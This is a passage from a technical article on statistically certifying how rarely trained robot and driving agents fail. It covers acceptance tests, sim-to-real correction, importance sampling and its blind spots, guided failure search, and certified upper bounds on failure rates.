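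"Fail" here means that the test did not show the failure rate to be below 5%, though the true rate may well be below it. A policy with a true rate of 4.6% would need roughly 15,000 episodes for an even chance of passing. Policies further from the threshold need much less testing. For a single condition, GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes are enough to pass with no failures, 306 with ten failures and 2,275 with 100. They suggest starting with a small number of episodes and adding more while a pass still looks possible. This saves effort, but the test won't have its stated 90% confidence without the correction for repeated looks described in the previous section.

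Without noise, the PPO policy on Ant exceeded its safety budget in 97.5% of episodes. With moderate sensor noise it never did, so it would have passed a test of safety alone. But it failed its task in 85.7% of the noisy episodes, up from 15.6% without noise. It presumably stayed within its safety budget because a robot that falls over early has no chance to break the speed limit, much as agent D was safe only because it never left the depot.

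For the policies that pass, the separate rates are again more informative than the combined rate. TRPO-Lagrangian had no safety violations in 10,000 episodes on Ant, so all of its failures there were task failures. This gives an upper bound of about 0.045% on its violation rate, less than a twentieth of the bound on the combined rate. On Point, most failures were safety violations, which occurred in 2.09% of episodes.

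### From passing conditions to an operational design domain

An operational design domain is the stated conditions under which a system is meant, or certified, to work. To find one, GS and colleagues tested every combination of three levels of sensor noise and three levels of action noise. The noise is scaled to the range of the signal, so a level of 0.05 corresponds to 5% of that range. These are the observed failure rates of the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on Point under Gaussian noise:

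| Action noise | No sensor noise | Sensor noise 0.05 | Sensor noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.87% | 38.89% | 67.39% |
| 0.05 | 3.10% | 39.65% | 67.28% |
| 0.10 | 2.96% | 39.55% | 68.15% |

The design domain consists of the grid points with bounds of at most 5%, which are the three without sensor noise. The failure rate rises to 68.15% under combined noise, almost entirely because of sensor noise. The policy tolerates inaccurate controls very well, so a buyer can tell from this table to spend money on better sensors.

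The failure rate crosses the threshold somewhere between sensor noise levels of 0 and 0.05, but the grid has no points between them. If the rate rises linearly there, it reaches 5% at a noise level of about 0.003, or 0.3% of a sensor's range. A robot with sensors accurate to 1% would then be outside the domain. GS and colleagues could locate the crossing more precisely with a finer grid at low noise levels, which would take 10,000 simulated episodes per point.

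The table also allows a rough estimate for expected use. Suppose a buyer's sensors are clean on 95% of trips, have noise of 0.05 on 4% and noise of 0.10 on 1%, while the controls are always accurate. The failure rate in service is then

$$0.95 \times 2.87\% + 0.04 \times 38.89\% + 0.01 \times 67.39\% = 4.96\%$$

Using the upper bounds instead of the observed rates gives 5.4%, so the buyer could not certify the policy. If the sensors were noisy twice as often, the estimate would be 7.0%, and more than half of the failures would come from a tenth of the trips. Whether the policy passes depends on the weights, which only the buyer can measure, from records of its own equipment.

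When a policy is near the threshold, chance partly determines which conditions it passes. The Car policy failed without noise but passed with Gaussian action noise of 0.05 and 0.10, so its certified domain excludes the noise-free condition, which should be the easiest. The three observed failure rates were 4.60%, 4.44% and 4.35%, each with a standard error of about 0.2 points, so they are consistent with action noise having no effect. A buyer should distrust a certified domain with such gaps and run more episodes near its edge.

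GS and colleagues describe the same policy as unreliable when its actions are delayed, but in their detailed results it passed all six conditions with a delay of two or five steps and failed all three without a delay. This difference may be real, because a five-step delay also reduced the PPO policy's failure rate on Car from 19.5% to 12.4%. A car with delayed controls may cover less ground and so meet fewer hazards, which would fit the drop in the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's reward from 23.4 to 18.6. This test alone would still be a poor reason to recommend slower controls.

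Averaging over the grid can hide the conditions that fail. In summarizing the Ant results under adversarial noise, GS and colleagues average the nine upper bounds to get 3.2%, which counts as a pass against the 5% threshold, although two of the bounds are 5.1% and 6.9%. The average would be meaningful if the nine conditions were equally common in service, but there is no reason to expect that.

### How much depends on the evaluator's noise

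The type of noise can matter as much as its amount. With action noise of 0.05, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on Ant failed in 13.1% of episodes with Gaussian noise and 3.4% with uniform noise, so it passed only the uniform-noise test. This is probably because Gaussian noise at this level is more spread out and occasionally produces a large error. A supplier who could choose the type of noise would therefore prefer uniform noise.

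On Point, uniform sensor noise of 0.05 raised the policy's failure rate to 25.2%, while an adversarial disturbance limited to 0.06 left it at 2.9%. An attack that finds the worst disturbance within a limit should do at least as much harm as random noise within a smaller one, so either the two limits use different scales or the attack is weak. The policy's passing all nine adversarial conditions on this task is therefore poor evidence that it would withstand a competent attacker.

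Changes labelled "hard" can cause fewer failures than those labelled "mild". When GS and colleagues rearranged the Car task's surroundings, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 18.9% of episodes with the mild changes and 15.8% with the hard ones. PPO failed in 90.9% and 68.3%, respectively. Changing the vehicle's mass and the friction by 25% made almost no difference to the TRPO-Lagrangian policy. None of the tests included a sensor stuck at one value or a camera that stays dirty for a whole trip, though both seem at least as likely in service as fresh random noise.

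### What the certificate leaves out

The researchers trained each policy once, with a single random seed. This is fine for a buyer who will use that exact policy, but it does not show that TRPO-Lagrangian is safer than PPO-Lagrangian, or that another policy trained the same way would pass. Suppose half of an algorithm's training runs produce a policy with a 3% failure rate and the other half produce one with an 8% failure rate. Testing one of these policies for 10,000 episodes would give a precise estimate of either 3% or 8%, but would not show that the other result was equally likely.

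Certifying a training method requires testing many policies, because each training run counts as one data point. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of a method's policies would pass, a developer would have to train 29 policies and see them all pass. Developers who frequently retrain have good reason to certify their training method.

The safety budget of 100 is generous. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, a robot can spend 10% of its time among hazards without failing. GS and colleagues also recalculated the TRPO-Lagrangian results for other budgets. These are the average upper bounds over the nine adversarial conditions:

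| Budget per episode | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 79.5% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| 50 | 37.6% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| 250 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

The adversarial noise barely affected the Point policy, so the last column is also a fair guide to its performance without noise. The policy exceeds a budget of 25, the average cost the algorithm aimed for in training, in close to half of all episodes. The same policy can therefore be "95% reliable" or fail almost every other time, depending on the budget. A buyer should set the budget according to the harm an unsafe step does, before seeing results like these.

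The certificate also includes a lower bound on average reward, which is close to useless for two of the three tasks. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the total reward of every episode lies between two known limits, $a$ and $b$. If $\hat\mu$ is the average reward over $N$ episodes and $\delta$ the allowed probability of error, the true average satisfies

$$\mu \ge \hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

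With 10,000 episodes and the correction for nine conditions, the square root is 0.015. Without noise, the Point policy's average reward was 21.7 and its lower bound was −278. Dividing that margin of 300 by 0.015 implies that the researchers allowed rewards to span 20,000. Under the heaviest noise, the average reward fell to 0.95 and the bound to −299. The two bounds are so close that a buyer comparing them could hardly tell that the robot works without noise and fails under the heaviest noise.

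On Ant, where the average reward was 2,863, the same margin of 300 gives an informative lower bound of 2,563. For Point, reducing the margin to 3 would take 100 million episodes. But if the rules of the task guaranteed that total reward stayed between −50 and 50, the existing data would give a margin of 1.5.

### Simulated and real success rates

GS and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their procedure in a real deployment. The most detailed comparisons of simulated and real results come from robot arms that pick up and move objects. Most of these robots learned from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but testing a frozen policy raises the same problems either way.

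Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER. They replayed recorded robot actions in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it moved like the real one. To make the scenes look like the real ones, they used photographs of the real background and put real textures on the objects. Simulated and real performance correlated strongly over about 1,500 evaluation episodes.

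Their aim was to rank policies, so that a researcher could tell which of two designs was better. They did not try to reproduce the actual success rates. The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's $r$, which is 1 if simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line. Li and colleagues point out that $r$ can change a lot through chance when the policies perform about equally well. They add a measure of ranking mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation:

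$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the simulator orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $N$ is the number of policies. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. An MMRV of 0.03 means that these ranking errors involve policies only about three percentage points apart.

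Neither $r$ nor the MMRV is enough for an acceptance test. If three policies fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of real trials and in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated ones, then $r$ is 1 and the MMRV is 0. But the simulated failure rates are ten times too low, so an evaluator who relied on them and required a failure rate below 5% would accept all three policies.

Agreement found with one set of robots and tasks may also not carry over to another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with real robots, using five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks under four kinds of change: the appearance of the scene, the positions of objects, the wording of instructions and the objects themselves. There were 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The average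 correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for a simulator called VLA-Arena and 0.79 for one called REALM, and the MMRV was 0.128, 0.060 and 0.030. (SIMPLER has no test with unfamiliar objects, so its averages cover only three kinds of change.)

These correlations are very uncertain because each is based on only five policies. With five points, $r$ has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The real success rates are also rough, since each policy made only five real attempts per task and kind of change. The comparison is good evidence that simulators differ a great deal, but weaker evidence about how well any one of them predicts reality.

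Its results on which kinds of change hurt performance most are more relevant to operational design domains. On real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by new positions, while changes in wording and appearance mattered less. REALM reproduced this order. In VLA-Arena, new positions hurt performance most and unfamiliar objects much less, so a design domain based on it could exclude the wrong conditions.

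Briefly training the policies on data from REALM raised REALM's average correlation with reality from 0.79 to 0.88. This is useful for a researcher ranking designs but awkward in an acceptance test, because the policy tested in the simulator would no longer be the one that goes into service. *A Practical Recipe* also warns that too much of this training can hide how badly a policy copes with unfamiliar conditions.

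### Correcting a simulator with real trials

An evaluator can measure a simulator's error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same situation. They also run many more trials in simulation alone. The estimate of real performance is

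$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average score in the $N$ extra simulations. The second is the average gap between the real score $Y_i$ and the simulated score $f_i$ in the $n$ paired trials. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as both sets of situations come from the same distribution.

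In the first experiment, a robot trained to put a tomato on a plate had to do the same with other objects. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object. The robot averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in the paired simulations, so the correction was +0.058. Adding this to the extra simulations' average of 0.174 gives a corrected estimate of 0.232. An evaluator who relied on the extra simulations alone would have understated the robot's performance by about a quarter.

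Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations. Each paired trial was one object that the robot attempted from five positions, so the 60 trials required 300 attempts. A 90% confidence interval from the real trials alone was 0.187 wide on average. Their method, SureSim, reduced the average width to 0.16, which is equivalent to saving about a quarter of the real trials.

They then tested $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model, on a similar task. The benefit depended on how closely the real and simulated scores moved together:

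| Test | Average real score | Average simulated score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato robot, new objects | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| $\pi_0$, three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

The method helps only if the gap between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. The gap did vary less in the first two tests, and simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. In the third, the gap varied twice as much as the real scores, and no amount of simulation narrowed the interval. The robot also fell short of a perfect score by 0.068 in simulation and by 0.017 in reality.

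The guarantee has a practical weakness because the extra simulations used different objects from the real trials. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the simulations used objects from a public library of 3D models, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones. If the library objects are easier or harder to grasp than the real ones, the correction will be slightly off. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

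### When real failures are rare

The third test is the closest to an acceptance test, because the robot almost always succeeded. The same loss of benefit is likely for other agents that rarely fail. Suppose each trial simply fails or succeeds, with a real failure rate $p$ and a simulated failure rate $q$, and let $b$ be the share of pairs in which both trials fail. For small rates, the variance of the real results is about $p$ and that of the gap is about

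$$p + q - 2b$$

This is less than $p$ only if $b$ is more than half of $q$, so the correction in this simple form helps only if more than half of the simulated failures also happen in the paired real trial. Even a simulator with exactly the right failure rate can fail to meet this condition. If a failure depends on chance events during a run, two runs from the same starting point will rarely fail together, and the gap then varies about twice as much as the real results, as it did in the third test.

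Badithela and colleagues try to reduce this problem by giving the real and simulated policies the same random seed. They also replace each simulated score with an average over 20 slightly different starting positions, which turns a yes-or-no result into something closer to a probability. Even so, they describe predicting the outcome of a particular real trial as extremely challenging.

The number of real trials also limits how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate. Every real failure either matches a failure in its simulated pair or doesn't, so

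$$p \le q + m$$

where $m$ is the share of pairs in which the real trial fails and the simulated one succeeds. Simulation can pin down $q$ as precisely as the evaluator likes, but only paired real trials provide direct evidence about $m$. After $n$ pairs without such a mismatch, the 95% upper bound on $m$ is about $3/n$.

The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on Point had a simulated bound of 3.28%. If someone built the robot, $m$ could be at most 1.72% for the real failure rate to meet the 5% threshold, and showing this would take about 175 paired trials without a mismatch. If five of the real trials failed and the simulation predicted all five, the real trials alone would give a bound of about 6%, and adding the simulation would lower it to just below 5%. If the simulation missed one of the five, the combined bound would be about 6%, no better than with the real trials alone.

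For an acceptance threshold of one in a million, this approach needs about three million paired real trials without a mismatch, even if the simulated failure rate is zero. None of these robot-arm studies comes near that scale. *A Practical Recipe* bases each real success rate on at most 45 trials, so even a policy that never failed could have a true failure rate of 6%. An evaluator claiming a much lower rate from simulation needs some other reason to believe that the simulator includes the rare events that cause real failures.

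## Finding and estimating failures too rare for random testing

Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million episodes takes about three million random test episodes without a failure, and nearly all of them cover situations the agent handles easily. An evaluator who knows which situations are dangerous can avoid most of this work by testing them more often than they occur in normal use.

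She may want an example of a failure, or an estimate of how often failures happen. One crash is enough for a developer to start debugging, but turning the results of a search into a rate requires knowing how heavily the test over-represented each situation. (The same is true of text-generating models, which have their own section below.)

### Importance sampling and the danger it misses

Importance sampling recovers a rate from a deliberately biased test. If a situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in service and $Q(x)$ in the test, each failure counts with a weight of $P(x)/Q(x)$:

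$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average for any $Q$ that can produce every situation in which the agent might fail.

Suppose a driving agent fails on 10% of trips over icy bridges, which make up 0.1% of all trips, and never fails elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A random test of 10,000 trips would contain one failure on average, and none at all 37% of the time. If the evaluator sends half of the trips over icy bridges instead, each of those trips has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 500 of the 5,000 icy trips fail, and the estimate is

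$$\frac{500 \times 0.002}{10{,}000} = 0.0001$$

The standard error is about 4.4% of the rate, which gives a 95% interval of 0.91 to 1.09 failures per 10,000 trips. Random testing would need more than five million trips to be this precise.

Now suppose the agent also fails on 10% of trips into low sun, which make up another 0.1% of all trips, and the evaluator doesn't know this. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000. If only one test trip in 100,000 involves low sun, a test of 10,000 trips has a 99% chance of containing no low-sun failure. In that case the estimate is 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, with the same narrow interval as before. The remaining 1% of tests contain a low-sun failure, which has a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100 and raises the estimate to about 101 in 10,000. The average over all possible tests is still 2 in 10,000, so the method is unbiased, but hardly any single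 test gives an estimate near that rate. A test ten times as long would still miss the low-sun failures 90% of the time, and would then give an even narrower interval around the wrong rate.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a test can underestimate the failure rate without any warning in the results. In its example, a disturbance $X$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if $X$ is at least $\gamma$ or at most $-k\gamma$, but the test draws disturbances centred on $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ = 3 and $k$ = 1, each side has a probability of 0.135%, so the true failure rate is 0.27%. The test draws a value of −3 or below only about once in a billion attempts, so the estimate settles on 0.135%. If $k$ is 0.9 instead, failures are more likely on the missed side, and the estimate is only 28% of the true rate. In both cases,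 the scatter of the results doesn't reveal the error, because every failure in the sample comes from the same side.

Evaluators often let an algorithm choose $Q$. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains why two popular algorithms carry the same risk. One of them, the cross-entropy method, starts with a mild level of danger, such as coming within ten metres of another car. It shifts the sampling distribution towards the runs that reached that level, then repeats with stricter levels until it reaches collisions. If the distribution has a single peak, it may end up covering only one kind of collision.

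Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by multiplying the probabilities of more common steps towards it. If one run in ten comes within ten metres of an obstacle, one in ten of those comes within five, and one in ten of those collides, the collision rate is 1 in 1,000. The algorithm produces the runs for each level by varying those that reached the previous level, so the runs can cluster around one kind of failure.

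Arief and colleagues tried both methods on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single peak underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, but its apparent error stayed below 5% in all but the most extreme version of the problem. Splitting underestimated the rate by 30% to 40%. A cross-entropy method with two peaks did well, but someone evaluating a real agent would not know how many peaks to allow. In problems with many variables, finding every important failure region may take too much computation to be practical, according to *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021).

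### Learning where an agent fails from weaker versions of it

When an agent rarely fails, testers have few clues about where it fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* describes how a DeepMind team worked around this problem in 2018, using two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a racing car around randomly shaped tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose, and a fall counted as a failure. Both tasks carried a large penalty for failing.

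The median humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, which is longer than the agent's training. Fitting a model of where failures happen would take many more episodes.

Earlier versions of the same agent had failed much more often, though, and the training process had recorded those failures. The team used the records to train a network $f(x)$ that predicts the probability of failure from a starting situation $x$. The network also received the stage of training as an input, so it could learn that later versions fail less often. The team left out records from the beginning of training, when agents fail very often.

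This predictor doesn't have to get the overall failure rate right. If it overstates the failure probability of every starting situation by a factor of 100, it still ranks the situations correctly, and both the search and the estimate work just as well. If early failures are 100 times as frequent as late ones and happen in the same places, the predictor learns where failures happen about 100 times faster.

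To search for a failure, the team drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. They repeated this with fresh draws until the agent failed. Checking a start with the network is cheap compared with running an episode. These are the average numbers of episodes needed to find one failure, with the median for five agents and the range in brackets:

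| Task | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) | 3,100 times |

The saving in time was smaller because the network also had to be trained. With training included, guided search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The team also tried repeating the starts that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but one agent had learned to handle all of those starts and still failed on others.

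A search result of this kind is only an example. The search found a failure every 33 episodes, so the humanoid fell on about 3% of the selected starts, roughly 3,000 times its rate on ordinary starts.

### The square-root rule

To estimate the rate, the team combined the predictor with importance sampling. It might seem best to test each start in proportion to its probability of failure. But the evaluator controls only the start of an episode, and chance decides much of what follows. The variance of the estimate then depends on the sum of $P(x)^2 f(x)/Q(x)$ over all starts, which is smallest when

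$$Q(x) = \frac{P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_P[\sqrt{f}]}$$

A track with a 64% failure probability should therefore get eight times as many runs as an equally common track with a 1% probability, instead of 64 times as many.

The evaluator draws starts at their natural frequency and keeps each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. She runs the agent on $T$ of the kept starts, counts each failure as $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$, divides the total by $T$, and multiplies the result by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over many ordinary starts. Computing that average requires no further runs of the agent. Errors in $f$ make the estimate less efficient but leave it correct on average, as long as $f$ is never zero where the agent can fail. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, as the low-sun example shows.

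The team measured how many episodes each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of tests. For driving, the guided estimate took 750 episodes and random testing took 11,000. For the humanoid, the guided estimate took 15,000 and random testing took 510,000. These reductions of about 14 and 34 times are far smaller than those for search, because an estimate has to cover all the ways an agent fails, while a search can stop at the easiest one.

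If the estimate can be off by a factor of three and implies ten failures a day, the true number could be from about 3 to 30. That is accurate enough to reject an agent that is 100 times too dangerous, but often not to approve one near the threshold.

Rough estimates are still useful for choosing between agents. The team compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training to find the safest. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, even after 500,000 episodes, so an evaluator could only choose among them by luck. Using the guided estimate, the team picked a version that was more than three times as reliable. The last version was not the safest because reliability rose and fell during training, as the probability of the forbidden move did in Pong.

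### Checks against millions of random runs

A rare-event estimate needs to be checked against a measurement that doesn't rely on the same guess about where failures are. The DeepMind team ran five million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid task, which measured the true failure rates to within about 5% and 20%, respectively. They then repeated the guided test many times and counted how often its estimate was off by more than a factor of three in either direction.

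Repeating the guided test would not have been enough without the independent evidence from the random runs. In the low-sun example, nearly all tests agree with one another but estimate half the true rate. However, that estimate is within a factor of three of the true rate, so it would count as a success by this measure. The team also compared the methods at narrower and wider margins, and the guided estimate remained clearly more efficient.

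This kind of check works only for failures common enough to appear in a very long random test. If an agent fails once in a billion episodes, a test of 20 million random episodes has about a 98% chance of containing no failures. The evaluator then has to argue that a method that worked for more frequent failures also works for rarer ones.

For the DeepMind method, that argument depends on weak and strong agents failing in similar situations. If training has removed some of the old failures, the test wastes some runs on situations that are now safe, which does little harm. A new kind of failure is worse, because the predictor wasn't trained on examples of it and the estimate will usually be too low. In Road Runner, for example, a predictor trained on the agent's earlier deaths would probably not have flagged the corner of the screen where the agent later learned to die.

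As a precaution in the humanoid tests, the team used a network that predicts a higher risk for starts unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random test's result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but the added test reveals a new kind of failure only if random testing alone would have found it.

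### Stress tests that produce examples

The DeepMind method chooses only how an episode begins, while adaptive stress testing also intervenes during the episode. It trains a second agent to make the first one fail. At each step, this tester adds a disturbance $a$, such as an error in the measured position of another car, and receives a reward of $\log p(a)$, which is higher for more probable disturbances. The tester is penalized if a run ends without a collision, and the penalty is larger if the cars never came close. It therefore learns to cause collisions with disturbances that are as probable as possible.

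Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The planner uses rules and numerical optimisation, so only the tester used reinforcement learning. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. The researchers also tried a diffusion model, which learned to generate noise patterns. They started with random patterns, retrained the model on the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and repeated the process.

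| Source of the noise | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

These figures all describe the same planner, but only the random test provides evidence of how often it would crash. The test's 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 0.15% of such manoeuvres under the assumed noise. The other two percentages measure how effectively the methods cause collisions.

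Warner and colleagues do not weight the collisions by their natural probability, so despite its title, their study gives examples of collisions but not a collision rate. Even a weighted rate would apply only to their noise model, which they set to the largest error a sensor would be allowed to have, without measuring any real sensor. This is a sensible choice for a search, since a sensor that meets the requirement should do no worse, but it would probably overstate the crash rate of a truck with good sensors.

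The two methods found different failures. Adaptive stress testing cost about 2 cents of computing per collision, against 52 cents for the diffusion model, but it is prone to mode collapse, where all the failures it finds follow a similar pattern. A developer might fix that pattern and wrongly conclude that the planner was safe. The diffusion model found more varied collisions, caused by noise that was more likely to occur. Avoiding four of its nine collisions would have required harder braking than the truck could manage, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

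Almost all of a tester's training data is uneventful, so training it is difficult for the same reason that random testing is slow. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Feng, Sun and colleagues, proposes dense learning, which concentrates the training on the few informative moments. The resulting test can estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic if the evaluator knows how probable each manoeuvre is both there and in the test, and weights the crashes accordingly. Without the weights, the test only provides examples of crashes, as adaptive stress testing does.

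### A weighted failure rate for a walking robot

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), by Feng, Tian and colleagues, extends dense learning from cars to other robots. It estimates that a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning, failed on 3.58 runs in 10,000. A failure could be a fall, a hard collision, getting stuck or not finishing the course in time, so the figure mixes harmful outcomes with harmless ones.

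The test placed bumps and hollows in the robot's path, choosing from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. A network trained on earlier failures scored the risk of each combination. When the highest score passed a set level, the test drew 99% of its choices in proportion to risk and 1% at random. Each choice had its own weight, and the weight of a whole run was the product:

$$W = \prod_t \frac{P(u_t)}{Q(u_t)}$$

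where $u_t$ is the terrain chosen at step $t$, given what has happened in the run so far.

The product of the step weights can vary enormously. If all combinations are equally common in ordinary use, the 1% of random choices caps each step's weight at 100. But two steps with that weight multiply to 10,000, and one failure with such a weight can dominate the estimate. The researchers added a guard that can switch off the biased sampling, depending on the weight accumulated so far.

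The estimate for the original robot came from about 120,000 weighted runs, which produced at least 681 failures. The same number of random runs would have produced about 43. Although the weighted runs produced about 16 times as many failures, they were not necessarily 16 times as informative, because that depends on how unequal the weights were.

After six rounds of extra training on risky terrain, He and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 1.47 in 10,000, down from 3.58. Both are proper rates, but the original 3.58 is itself a weighted estimate, whereas DeepMind used random runs as its reference. He and colleagues also used the same risk network to collect training data, to decide when a specialist policy should take over, and to choose the test terrain. A danger that the network fails to detect may therefore be missing from the training data, not trigger the specialist, and rarely appear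 in the test.

Unequal weights were a clear problem in their experiment with a physical robot arm, which learned from demonstrations to put a banana on a plate. They ran 50 weighted trials and calculated the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

which came to 12.44. By this measure, the 50 trials were worth about 12 equally weighted ones. The estimated failure rate of the original policy was 11.15%, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 16.7%. The researchers obtained the interval by resampling the 50 trials, which cannot account for a kind of failure that none of the trials contained.

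A high effective sample size also does not show that the test covered every danger. In the icy-bridge test it is about 5,000 out of 10,000, and a typical run gives the same value even if the agent also fails in low sun. A low value is still a good reason to distrust an estimate.

### Upper bounds that allow for missed regions

One remedy is to draw a share $\alpha$ of each test sample from situations that seem dangerous and the rest from ordinary use, at natural frequencies. No weight can then exceed $W_{\max} = 1/(1-\alpha)$. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* to certify how rarely a controller fails to meet its specification from a viable initial set. Such a set contains starting conditions from which the controller is supposed to meet that specification.

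Weighted results are no longer simple counts, so the exact binomial bound does not apply. Dietrich and colleagues prove another bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\beta$:

$$p \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max}$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the weighted estimate from $N$ runs, and $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted outcomes. The last term depends only on $N$, the confidence level and the largest possible weight, so it remains even if no run fails.

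The method was tested on a cruise-control system and a simulated drone, neither of which used reinforcement learning. For the drone, a million weighted runs gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, and a million ordinary runs gave 1.43%, both at 99.9999% confidence. A separate random test with 100 million runs put the true rate at about 1.37%. The model of the dangerous region had missed some of the drone's failures, but the bound still held.

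This is a true bound on a failure rate and has been checked independently, but on systems that fail about 1% of the time. The last term makes the method much less attractive for rare failures. Suppose the evaluator of the driving agent sends half of 10,000 test trips over icy bridges and draws the other half at natural frequencies, so that the largest weight is 2. A typical test contains no low-sun failures and gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The 95% upper bound is about 18 in 10,000, which is above the true rate of 2 in 10,000. But a random test of the same size with one failure gives an upper bound of 4.7 in 10,000.

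If icy bridges are the only danger, the two methods give about the same bound, 1.18 in 10,000, after a million trips. Importance sampling gives the lower of the two bounds only in tests longer than that. Its apparent precision after 10,000 trips came from assuming there was no other danger.

An evaluator who knows nothing about where the agent fails needs a very long test to find rare failures reliably. If all situations are divided into a million groups that are equally common in service, at least one group gets no more than a millionth of her random draws on average, however she distributes them. If the agent always fails in that group and nowhere else, its failure rate is one in a million, and a random test of fewer than about three million episodes has more than a 5% chance of missing it. Working through the groups one by one would still take up to a million episodes. To rely on a shorter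 test, she has to assume something about where failures can occur.

Arief and colleagues explicitly assume that if a situation causes a failure, every more extreme one does too. Under this assumption, a car that copes with a certain pattern of braking by the vehicle ahead also copes with all gentler patterns. Their method counts a situation as a possible failure unless known safe results rule it out. It then estimates the probability of this set of possible failures, which is an upper limit on the true failure rate. It uses a neural network to simplify the set's boundary so that sampling stays efficient.

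In a simulation of one car following another for 60 seconds, about 1,000 runs were enough to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. The runs took about 400 seconds, and the researchers estimate that random testing would have taken 3.7 months. The following car used a simple formula to keep its distance, but the researchers say even this task only comes close to meeting their assumption. A reinforcement-learned driver may fit the assumption less well. If hard braking was common in its training and moderate braking was rare, it could handle hard braking but crash under moderate braking, and the upper limit on the crash rate would no longer be guaranteed.

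## The crash record of driverless taxis

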